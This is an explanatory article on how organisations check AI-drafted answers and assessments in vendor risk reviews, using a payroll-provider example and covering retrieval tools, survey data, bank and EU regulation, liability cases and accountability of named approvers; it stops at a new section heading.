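# Human review of generative AI drafts in vendor and third-party risk assessments

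## How vendor reviews work and where generative AI is used in them

In a third-party risk assessment, or vendor review, an organisation examines an outside company before relying on it, and again at intervals while the relationship lasts. The outside company, called the third party or vendor, may be a cloud host, a payroll bureau, a maintenance contractor, or any other supplier whose failure could harm the organisation. The organisation asks how the vendor protects data and keeps its service running, reads the vendor's supporting documents, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

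Respondents at the vendor answer the questions, and assessors at the customer judge the answers and the evidence. Most of the questions are about controls, which are safeguards the vendor should be able to show it has, such as a regular check on who can open sensitive records. Both groups now have generative AI, software that writes new text when given instructions. Respondents can use it to draft answers and assessors can use it to draft judgements of them, so AI may draft both the answer and the assessment before anyone has compared either with the evidence. Both companies therefore have to decide which drafts a person must check and what to check them against.

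### From intake to renewal

Suppose an employer with 2,000 staff wants to outsource its payroll to a provider that will hold every employee's name, salary and bank details. The review in this example follows the usual steps.

A manager in the personnel department first fills in an intake form describing the service, the data it touches, and when it has to start. The assessor uses the form to assign a tier based on inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for the vendor's safeguards. Payroll goes in the top tier because stolen bank details could harm every employee and an outage on payday would delay their wages. A low-risk vendor, such as the firm that waters the office plants, may not receive a questionnaire.

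Companies draw these lines quite differently. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,465 practitioners published by a seller of assessment software, found that about two-thirds of participants assess a vendor if it is critical to the business, sees their most confidential information or could affect their regulatory compliance. On average, participants assess 36% of their vendors. KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026) puts the share of a company's vendors that warrant a deep look at perhaps 10 to 20%. In Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026), also a software seller's survey, 43% of the financial institutions classed no more than 5% of their vendors as critical. Placing a vendor in too low a tier is hard to correct, because the vendor then skips most of the steps that might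 have exposed the mistake.

The payroll provider gets a questionnaire of 170 questions, which is an ordinary length. In the 2025 survey behind EY's *How AI navigates third-party risk in a rapidly changing risk landscape*, 45% of companies reported questionnaires of 101 to 200 questions and another 36% reported 201 to 350. The employer then has to wait for a reply. Of ProcessUnity's participants, 60% said that vendors typically take four months or more to reply, and they estimated that 27% of vendors never do.

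The provider returns its answers with documents including its access policy and a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's report on its controls. One of the 170 questions asks whether the provider regularly reviews who can open the bank-detail records. The provider answers that it does so every quarter, and its policy requires this. But the accountant's table of tests, far into the SOC 2 report, shows that the provider could produce records for only three of the year's four reviews.

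An assessor who reaches that table writes a finding on what is missing, how serious it is, and what the provider must do by when. ProcessUnity's participants said that 43% of vendor responses, on average, need this kind of follow-up. Someone with the authority to bind the employer then approves the provider, approves it on conditions, or turns it down. That person is under pressure to approve. In the same survey, 18% of organisations completed no repairs before the vendor started work, and only 16% completed 90% or more. Among those that completed half or less, 66% blamed a shortage of staff time and 46% an immediate need for the vendor.

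After the contract starts, the assessor watches for breaches, changes of ownership and bad news, asks for each new SOC 2 report, and repeats some or all of the review at renewal. Many companies do little of this. Among ProcessUnity's participants, 27% receive updates on a vendor's condition once a year and 18% never do.

The staff time that assessments take explains much of the interest in AI. One assessment takes more than 40 hours at 63% of the organisations that ProcessUnity surveyed, and more than 160 hours at 28%. In Ncontracts' sample, 63% of institutions have one or two people dedicated to the work, and about half oversee more than 300 vendors. As a rough example, an institution with 300 vendors, 5% of them critical, has 15 deep reviews to do. At 160 hours each, these take 2,400 hours, which is more than one person works in a year.

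### What counts as evidence

Many customers write their own questions. Others start from a standard set, so that a vendor can answer once and reuse the work. Shared Assessments, a membership body, introduced the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) in 2005. It covers a wide range of risks, from endpoint security to continuity of service. The Cloud Security Alliance's Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) is narrower and asks cloud providers about their security controls, mostly through yes-or-no questions with room for comment. ProcessUnity found that 26% of customers used an industry standard such as these, 25% their own questionnaire, 24% a mixture, and 24% one drawn from regulations.

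People doubted security questionnaires well before tools began drafting the answers. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, lists the usual complaints. The answers describe one moment and may be out of date by the time the vendor starts work. The customer has little means of verifying them. Often nobody evaluates them properly, and a vendor passes because it returned the form. Each questionnaire also takes the vendor 5 to 15 hours, and a large company may have hundreds to complete each month. Lee wrote for Vanta, which sells an alternative, and names no source for the figure that only 34% of risk professionals believe the answers. The complaints are still reasonable. A respondent wants the sale to go through, may not run the control in question, and has every reason to paste in last year's answer. It is therefore fairer to compare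 a tool's drafts with this practice than with answers a careful expert writes from scratch.

Audit reports carry more weight because someone outside the vendor has examined it. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses the vendor against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, commonly six to twelve months. A Type I report on the payroll provider could confirm that a quarterly access review is documented and sensibly designed, but only a Type II report could show that one quarter's review left no record.

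The payroll provider's report is a Type II covering twelve months. It opens with the accountant's opinion, continues with management's assertion and a description of the system, and ends with the table of tests and results. An accountant can give a clean overall opinion and still list exceptions in the table, so a person or machine that skims the report can get it wrong. Two other passages deserve attention. One lists controls that the customer must run itself, such as closing the accounts of its own payroll clerks when they leave. The other names suppliers that the accountant did not test, which for a payroll provider often include the company that hosts its servers.

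An ISO 27001 certificate is issued after a certification body audits a company's management system against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The audits normally follow a three-year cycle, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate is a page or two long and gives the scope and dates but no test results, so an assessor has to check that the scope includes the payroll platform and not just, for example, the provider's head office.

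Integrity due diligence is meant to establish whom the employer is dealing with, which none of these documents shows. The assessor traces the vendor's owners, searches sanctions lists for the company and the people behind it, and checks news and court records for fraud, bribery or similar trouble. Most of the evidence comes from outside the vendor. A name search can wrongly flag a director who shares a name with a sanctioned person. It can also miss a company that is off limits but not on any list. The US Treasury, for example, treats a company as blocked when blocked persons together own half or more of it.

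### How a tool finds and writes an answer

These tools generate text with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, adding a likely continuation of the text so far. The model does not have the payroll provider's access policy unless it is supplied. Even without the policy, it can produce a fluent answer about whether the provider reviews access rights, because it was trained on thousands of similar policies.

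Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies the missing documents. In the payroll case it would run as follows.

1. The software splits the access policy, the SOC 2 report and the other files into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. It indexes them. A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
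3. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector as well and retrieves the passages closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.
4. The language model receives the question and the retrieved passages, with an instruction to answer from those passages only and, in a careful design, to return "no evidence found" if they do not contain the answer.
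5. The software attaches a citation, usually a file name and page, to each statement.

The model writes only from the text retrieved in the third step. If the search returns the policy but misses the accountant's table, the draft will report a quarterly review and cite a real page for it. The citation lets a reader find the passage, but the reader still has to judge whether it supports the answer. Splitting the documents can also cause errors, for instance by separating an exception in a table from the control it belongs to.

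Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide to what an assessor wants to know. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at the stage where a customer picks questions from its stock for a given vendor. It gives the example of "Is there a documented access control policy?" and "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" A similarity search would rate these as close because both concern access control, but the first asks whether a document exists and the second asks whether people do what it requires. A customer whose tool picked only the first would not learn that a quarterly access review was missing. The example is an illustration, not a measured failure, but the same problem could plausibly occur when a vendor's tool uses this kind of search to find old answers.

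Their remedy is to search by label. The system groups questions by similarity, letting one question sit in several groups, and a language model names what each group has in common. The policy question might then carry the labels "Access Control" and "Policy Definition", and the other "Access Control" and "Review Periodicity". To rank a question, the system averages the cosine similarity between the user's request and each of that question's labels. Nour Eldin and colleagues compared this with plain search on three requests, with a language model as judge giving marks out of 100:

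| Search method | Backup frequency and retention | Monitoring and incident response | Both topics together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 28 | 78 | 70 | 58 |
| Similar meaning | 58 | 90 | 62 | 70 |
| Labels | 65 | 88 | 72 | 75 |

Labels did better overall but slightly worse on the second request. Twenty-five people, mostly students, rated only the first request and also preferred labels, by 3.95 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. These results are weak evidence for the size of the gain because there were only three requests, the same model did both the labelling and the judging, and five of the six question sets were synthetic. The sixth was a CAIQ with 260 questions in 17 domains.

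The fastest version of the method produced less accurate labels. It gives a new question the labels of its nearest neighbours without calling a language model. This took 0.22 seconds, compared with 368 seconds for labelling each question separately. The machine judge scored the correctness of the copied labels at 1.8 out of 5, against 4.8 for separate labelling. The human raters, working with a different pair of standards, found a smaller gap, 3.74 against 4.53. A customer who wanted to rely on copied labels would have to test them on its own questions.

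### What each side uses the tools for

A respondent's tool is mostly a RAG system over the vendor's own past questionnaires, policies and audit reports. It matches each incoming question to the vendor's earlier statements and drafts an answer for a person to approve or edit. Loopio, which sells such a tool, claims that it generates answers only from a single approved library, unlike products that aim for plausible text. That would prevent pure invention, but the tool could still use an outdated library entry or an old answer to a slightly different question. The hours that Lee describes help explain the demand for these tools, and customers have reasons to keep sending questionnaires. *5 Steps of the Security Questionnaire Process to Automate Today* (Giles, 2025), also written for Vanta, reports that almost half of the organisations in a Vanta survey had seen a vendor suffer a data breach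 since they began working together.

Assessors have more varied uses for generative AI than vendors do. A tool can score the intake form, choose the questions, and pull facts out of documents, such as the period a SOC 2 report covers and the exceptions in it. It can also set each answer beside the evidence, summarise the file, write follow-up questions and propose a rating. Most of these uses were already available in 2023, when RSM's *Effective utilization of generative AI in third-party risk management programs* listed intake scoring, a risk score for the vendor's answers, follow-up questions and a search of contracts for missing terms. A practitioner's post from the professional association ISACA adds that software can check the customer's own staff, by flagging a manager's statement that no data will go to the vendor when the type of service suggests otherwise. In the payroll case, this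 would catch a personnel manager who ticked "no personal data" to save time.

The sellers imply different views about what people should still read. In Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026), the tool points out gaps, inconsistencies and changes since the last submission, and a human reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient. RSM imagined an employee who reads only the unfavourable answers and checks that none are blank. Nobody would then read the provider's "yes, every quarter", or catch a false pass (a control marked as met when it is not), because false passes are always among the favourable answers.

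EY imagines a future in which AI agents at the customer and the vendor draft a repair plan together for a person to review.

### How many companies use them

| Survey | Who was asked | Finding on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessUnity, with the Ponemon Institute | 1,465 risk practitioners | 19% have adopted AI fully and 25% partly; 19% have no plans to |
| KPMG | 851 managers and executives, in 2025 | 50 to 58% claim to use AI; 22% find it very effective |
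| EY, with Oxford Economics | Companies worldwide, in 2025 | Adoption "still relatively low"; 13% have optimised technology and automation |

Each of the three publishers sells software or advice for vendor reviews, and none of their headline figures is as firm as it looks. ProcessUnity's 44% is based on usable replies from about 3% of the people in the sampling frame, and those who replied may well run better risk programmes than those who did not. KPMG's figures are inconsistent with each other. In the same survey's results on how effective AI has been, only 13 to 15% of participants say they do not use it, which would put use at around 85%. A survey by Deloitte, which also sells these services, is consistent with EY's. *Assessing AI’s impact on third party risk management* reports early maturity and only a small percentage of organisations using AI to understand their exposure to vendors.

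Much of the spread probably comes from the breadth of the term "AI". Deloitte's definition includes machine learning and other automation as well as generative models, and an EY partner says most teams still rely on old capabilities such as recognising text in scanned documents. About half of customers with a formal programme probably use a tool they would call AI. The share who let a language model draft assessments is probably smaller, but these surveys don't measure by how much. They also cover only customers, not the vendors who answer security questionnaires. The closest available figure for those vendors comes from Loopio, which sells a platform for both sales proposals and security questionnaires. It reports more than 1,700 client companies but doesn't separate out those that use its AI.

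## Drafts, recommendations, decisions and attestations: who answers for what

Who has to answer for an AI-drafted statement depends on what people have done with it. For example, the payroll provider's tool might write, "We review access to bank-detail records every quarter", although the SOC 2 report shows that one review left no record. The sentence harms nobody while it sits unread in the tool, but it can do harm once a respondent sends it to the employer or the employer approves the provider because of it.

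| Output | Definition | Payroll example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Text from a tool on which nobody has yet relied | The sentence about quarterly reviews, before anyone sends it | Nobody outside the company; inside it, whoever runs the tool |
| Recommendation | A proposed rating or course of action that a person may accept or reject | "Low risk, approve", on the manager's screen | The assessor who puts it forward |
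| Decision | An act that binds the organisation | The employer's approval of the provider | The employer, through the person with authority to approve |
| Attestation | A statement of fact that an organisation makes to another party and can be held to | The completed questionnaire | The provider |

A person relies on a text when they act on it, or let a process act on it, without independently establishing what it says. A respondent who only corrects a draft's grammar and submits it has relied on it and made it the provider's attestation, while one who opens the SOC 2 report, finds the missing quarter and writes a new answer has not. At the customer, there is usually a recommendation between the draft and the decision. The assessor's tool drafts a rating, the assessor recommends it to a manager, and the manager's acceptance makes it the employer's decision.

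The same sentence can be attested to more than once. The employer's assessor may copy the provider's answer into the risk file, and a year later a colleague may rely on that file to tell an insurer that the payroll provider reviews access quarterly. The employer has then attested to a claim whose only source is the provider's AI tool.

Being accountable for an error is also different from causing it. The answer was untrue because a search returned the policy and missed the accountant's table. Whoever is accountable has to explain the answer, correct it and bear the loss. Here the provider is accountable to the employer, even though none of the provider's employees wrote the sentence. The provider may be able to recover some of the loss from the company that sold it the tool, but that depends on their contract and doesn't change what the provider owes the employer. An investigation needs to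 establish both the cause, so that the search can be fixed, and who is accountable, so that the employer can be compensated.

Human checks and sign-offs are easily confused. In a human check, a person with the power to change or stop an output compares it with the evidence for it. A sign-off is a recorded approval. It may or may not follow a human check, and most company records show only the sign-off.

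### Four hard cases

Suppose a payroll provider adds a chatbot to the page where it publishes its security documents. A customer's assessor asks whether the provider reviews access rights, and the chatbot answers "yes, quarterly". Although nobody at the provider has seen this answer, it counts as an attestation rather than a draft once it reaches a customer who may reasonably rely on it. The provider put the chatbot there to answer customers, and they cannot tell that the company has not adopted the answer as its own. A notice that answers are unverified, or a contract clause that excludes earlier statements, would weaken the customer's claim to have relied reasonably. An assessor who needs the fact should therefore get it in the questionnaire or the contract.

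**A tool closes a finding.** The assessor has recorded the missing review as a finding. The provider uploads a spreadsheet, and the employer's tool changes the finding's status to "resolved". This is a recommendation if the finding stays open until a person confirms the change. If the finding drops off the list of open items without that confirmation, it is a decision, because the employer has stopped asking for a repair and accepted whatever risk remains. Whoever authorised the tool to close findings answers for that decision, even if they never saw the spreadsheet.

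**Low-risk vendors are approved automatically.** A firm that waters office plants, for example, fills in a form, falls into the lowest tier and receives a contract the same afternoon. A person made that decision earlier, for the whole class of vendors, by adopting the approval rule. This is a defensible use of staff time, but it moves most of the judgement into the tiering. If a language model reads the intake form and assigns the tier, its output determines whether anyone reviews the vendor. Sharma, an IT risk and compliance specialist writing in *Compliance Week*, warns that a single checkbox can make a vendor seem safe while most of its risks go unexamined. If a payroll company is wrongly placed in the lowest tier and approved, the owner of the rule answers for it.

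**A manager always accepts the proposed rating.** Formally, the tool recommends and the manager decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered a comparable division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

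Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court set out three conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects on the person, or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

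The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the score's effect, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in the grant of credit. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the doubtful point was whether the score counted as a decision, and the Court settled it from the German court's description of how lenders use scores.

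The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind it, even though the score had in practice decided her application. The lender might have to explain that logic but generally could not, because it does not have the information.

The judgment does not cover cases within a single company where a manager approves whatever a tool proposes. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018. In their view, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and whoever oversees the decision needs the authority and competence to change it.

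None of this legally applies to most vendor reviews, because Article 22 protects natural persons. A payroll company that fails an assessment has no claim under it, but a freelance bookkeeper who trades under her own name might have one. A director whose name wrongly matches a sanctions list might also have a claim if the match ends the deal and affects the director seriously enough, though that is much less certain.

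The judgment's reasoning applies well to vendor reviews. A rating that settles the outcome in almost every case is in effect a decision, whatever the workflow calls it. When a company tests itself this way, however, a high acceptance rate does not prove that the checks were empty, because a manager who accepted all of the last 200 ratings may have checked every one and found them right. The German court's finding also concerned low scores that led to refusals, whereas in vendor reviews the favourable ratings need more attention because they contain the false passes. If a manager questions every "high risk" rating but accepts every "low risk" rating without checking it, the tool's "high risk" ratings are recommendations and its "low risk" ratings are in effect decisions.

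The explanation problem also carries over. If an auditor asks why the employer rated the provider "low risk" and the manager can only point to the tool, the manager is in the same position as the lender. Before anyone relies on a rating, the employer should get the reasons for it from the tool's seller.

### What US bank regulators expect

Banks face the most detailed expectations. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), issued by three US regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), sets out how a bank should choose and monitor its vendors. A bank that uses a third party keeps the same responsibility as if it did the work itself. It may get outside help with its due diligence, but this "does not abrogate" its responsibility to manage the relationship safely and lawfully. The bank should evaluate whoever provides the help, consider how the conclusions fit its own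 planned use of the vendor, and assess the risk of relying on them.

In a footnote, the regulators count a third-party assessment service used by a bank as a third party itself and expect the bank to include it in its risk management. A hosted tool that reads SOC 2 reports for a bank fits that description. The bank should therefore review the tool's seller before using the tool to review the payroll provider.

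The guidance gives the board of directors ultimate responsibility for oversight and makes management responsible for policies and procedures. It also calls for staff with the necessary knowledge at every stage. When a bank cannot get the information it wants from a vendor, it should document the gap and consider how to reduce the resulting risk. That is a reason to keep a tool's "no evidence found" in the file and not let a later draft obscure it. The guidance does not address AI specifically. Some commenters had asked for material on AI, but the regulators replied that they would keep to general principles.

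They also stressed that the guidance lacks the force of law. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement. According to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, the agencies concluded that people had applied the 2023 text as a checklist, which led to heavy oversight of relationships that posed little risk. The proposal has four components: risk identification and assessment, risk oversight, acceptance of the residual risk, and governance. A relationship would warrant heightened oversight only if a disruption or breach could cause serious harm and there was a material likelihood of that happening.

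A bank could then put fewer vendors through a deep review, so more approvals would depend on the initial risk assessment, and an AI draft of that assessment would matter more than it does today. Mondaq's *Federal Financial Agencies Shift Third Party Risk Management* reports that institutions would keep ultimate responsibility for sound practices, and that departing from the guidance would not in itself lead to supervisory action, although a resulting violation of law still could. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives the law firm's interpretation that banks would remain liable for what their service providers do in regulated activities.

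The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. The 2023 guidance applies until they adopt a final text.

Banks also have guidance on models, the quantitative methods they use for estimates such as credit losses. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the previous main text in 2011. Many discussions of AI in banking still cite it, but it is no longer in force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced its replacement on 17 April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) because the agencies consider both novel and rapidly evolving. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following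 it.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A statistical model that estimates a vendor's chance of failing within a year could still fall within the federal model guidance, but a language model that drafts the paragraph explaining that estimate does not. One product may do both, in which case the guidance would apply at most to the part that produces the estimate.

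The sentence after the exclusion states that a bank's own risk management and governance should still guide its controls on the excluded tools. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, highlights this sentence. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a note by the consultancy CRA dated 9 July 2026, still described that request as planned.

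### Rules elsewhere, and the EU AI Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. Before signing a contract, the firm must identify and assess the relevant risks, check for conflicts of interest, carry out due diligence on the provider and make sure the provider is suitable. It must also keep a register of its contracts for technology services. The article does not prohibit using a tool to draft the due diligence, but well-written drafts do not fulfil the firm's duty unless someone has established that the provider is suitable.

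The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024 version) lists questions that prosecutors ask when they judge a company under investigation. Several concern AI, including AI used in the compliance programme itself. Prosecutors ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess AI, how it monitors and enforces accountability for AI use, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. These questions are not rules, but a company that uses AI to screen vendors for bribery risk would struggle to answer them with a list of sign-offs.

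In an October 2025 letter about third-party service providers, New York's Department of Financial Services reminded the firms it supervises that they may not delegate responsibility for complying with its cybersecurity regulation to a provider. The regulation also requires a yearly attestation, in which a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign either a certification that the firm materially complied or an acknowledgment that it did not. A certification must be based on enough data and documentation to show that it is accurate. Because the regulation covers vendor security, that evidence can include an AI-drafted vendor assessment.

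The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, holds firms fully accountable for their regulatory obligations when they outsource. Its model risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to set capital. Unlike the new US guidance, the principles define a model to include methods with qualitative output, which could cover a system that drafts text. Under the principles, a bank should also give a named senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework.

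The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in a November 2025 consultation paper, which proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions and expressly included generative AI and AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Measuring reliance is useful for vendor reviews because it distinguishes a tool whose summary an assessor reads alongside the SOC 2 report from one whose rating goes straight into an approval, even if both run on the same model.

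The EU AI Act's strictest duties for tools that companies may lawfully use, including human oversight and record-keeping, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring of people and certain decisions about public benefits, but not assessing a company as a supplier. A vendor review tool could still count as high-risk if, for example, a customer used it to select individual freelancers or to judge the creditworthiness of a sole trader. The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category if they only perform a preparatory task, but never if they profile people.

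The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date affects an ordinary review of the payroll provider.

Across these texts, an organisation remains responsible when it uses a tool. The texts differ much more on whether a particular person must approve each output. They mostly leave that to the organisation, which then needs its own rule for which outputs a person must check.

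### What an untrue answer can cost

The clearest legal cases about untrue security answers come from insurance and government contracts, where the recipient can take back something concrete, such as coverage or payment.

In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company's application for cyber insurance included a statement, signed by its chief executive, that it required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for administrative access to its systems. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company used this protection only on its firewall and not on its servers. It asked the federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as though it had never existed. The company agreed within weeks, so the court did not have to rule on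 the disputed facts.

An insurance application is much like a vendor questionnaire. Someone answers questions about controls from whatever information is available, and an executive signs the form. Illinois law lets an insurer rescind the contract over a misstatement that materially affected the risk it accepted, even if the applicant did not mean to deceive. If a company states that it uses multi-factor authentication because a tool found a policy requiring it, but the control is not in place, the company could lose its cover over an honest mistake.

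The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from those who knowingly make false claims for its money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Sending one wrong answer after a reasonable check is unlikely to be reckless, but sending hundreds of AI-drafted answers that nobody has read could be, if the sender knows that the tool often mistakes having a policy for following it.

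Two such cases were settled in 2025, without a court finding either organisation liable. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 for its protection of sensitive defence information, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that its true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the figure for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 in September to settle allegations that included the reporting of a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist.

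MORSECORP's case also shows that an attestation can need correcting after it is sent. If the payroll provider learns in March that its January answer was wrong, leaving that answer in place is a new decision made by people, whatever tool drafted it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the one case here in which software produced the untrue statement. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on the airline's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

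British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

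The case does not prove how courts will treat a modern language model, because the conversation took place in November 2022 and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. It is also a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, so it does not bind other courts. The point about reasonable reliance might go against a business customer, because Moffatt was a grieving traveller, while the employer's assessor has the job of questioning what vendors say and may have the SOC 2 report at hand.

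| Case | Untrue statement, as found or alleged | Outcome | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers v. International Control Services | The company required a second proof of identity for administrative access | Insurance rescinded by agreement | No sign of it |
| MORSECORP | A security score of 104 | $4.6 million settlement | No sign of it |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | A security score of 98 for a campus-wide system | $875,000 settlement | No sign of it |
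| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Travellers could claim the bereavement fare after flying | About C$812 to the customer | A chatbot of unknown design |

These examples support the conclusion that courts and agencies look at who made a statement, to whom, and what followed from it, though none is a ruling on an AI-drafted security questionnaire. A vendor would be unwise to expect a different approach because a tool wrote the words. In a dispute between two private companies, much will depend on the contract, which may make the questionnaire answers warranties or exclude them altogether.

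Fewer cases of this kind involve customers, because a mistaken approval usually stays in the customer's own files. The employer that approved the payroll provider on the basis of a bad draft hasn't misled anyone yet, but it may still have to explain the approval to a regulator, or to 2,000 employees whose bank details have leaked. An untrue answer from the provider would help the employer defend the approval, but less so if the employer already had the table that contradicted the answer.

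### Whether a named approver secures accountability

Companies commonly put a person's name on each approval. In a sponsored post for ISACA, ProcessUnity recommends that AI analyse the data and propose next steps while final decisions about vendor risk "still involve human review". That phrase could mean that the person reads the evidence or only that they click a button to approve.

The argument for a named approver has some merit. An AI-assisted review involves the seller who built the tool, the colleague who configured it, the manager who filled in the intake form and the assessor who ran the tool. If the result is wrong, each can plausibly blame another. A named approver gives the auditor someone to question, and an approver who expects questions has a reason to check the work before signing. An approver with authority can also stop a bad approval, which the tool's seller cannot. Sharma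 makes a version of this argument, observing that companies rarely name the person whose judgement clears a vendor's request. The UK requires a named senior manager for similar reasons.

These steps assume that the approver has a reason to check the draft, time to check it, and the power to stop a contract. An approver without time can't check much, however motivated, and one with the power to stop a contract is unlikely to use it if everyone knows that payroll must go live on Monday.

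In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described what happens when those assumptions fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,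 and the crew had to take over an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they faced.

For a manager reading a vendor review, a green "control met" beside a policy citation is like the control-panel light. A policy that requires quarterly reviews shows that someone gave the instruction, while the accountant's table shows whether staff carried it out. If bank details later leak through an account that a quarterly review would have closed, investigators will find the manager's name on the approval. They may conclude that the manager should have been more careful, and the tool will keep citing policies as proof of practice.

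An approver formally has much more control than a pilot in a falling aircraft. The manager has days to decide and can open the SOC 2 report, question the provider or refuse to sign. For a single high-risk vendor with a competent assessor, the manager may have that control in practice too. This is less likely where one or two people do all the reviews, as at most of the institutions Ncontracts surveyed. Elish's objection concerns the control people actually have, so a company that answers it by citing approvers' formal powers should be able to show that they sometimes say no.

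The law already holds the organisation to account, which answers part of the objection. The manufacturer lost its insurance, the contractor paid the settlement, and Air Canada could not blame its chatbot, so the approver does not shield the company from outsiders. But the company can still shift blame internally. It can pay the customer, dismiss the manager and renew its licence for the tool, and the next manager will then face the same green light.

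Companies can also divide accountability by what each person controls. Sharma suggests settling four matters before AI speeds up a vendor review: who turns laws and policies into steps in the process, what evidence is sufficient, who may stop or escalate a request, and who may make exceptions and on what grounds. This spreads blame across several people, including those who can change the tool. But with four owners, each may assume that another has read the table, so the division helps only if the record states what each was supposed to examine.

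Elish's objection is a good reason to doubt what a signature proves, but not a reason for companies to remove the names. Without a named approver, the auditor would have no one to ask, and no one would have a personal reason to look. It is better to hold people responsible according to what they could control. In the payroll case, the respondent's team answers for sending a claim without comparing it with the provider's own audit report. The owner of the employer's tool answers for a search that treats a policy as proof of practice. The manager answers for the missing quarter if they were shown the table and had time to read it. If they saw only the green light, the person who designed that screen bears more of the responsibility.

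## How unreviewed outputs go wrong

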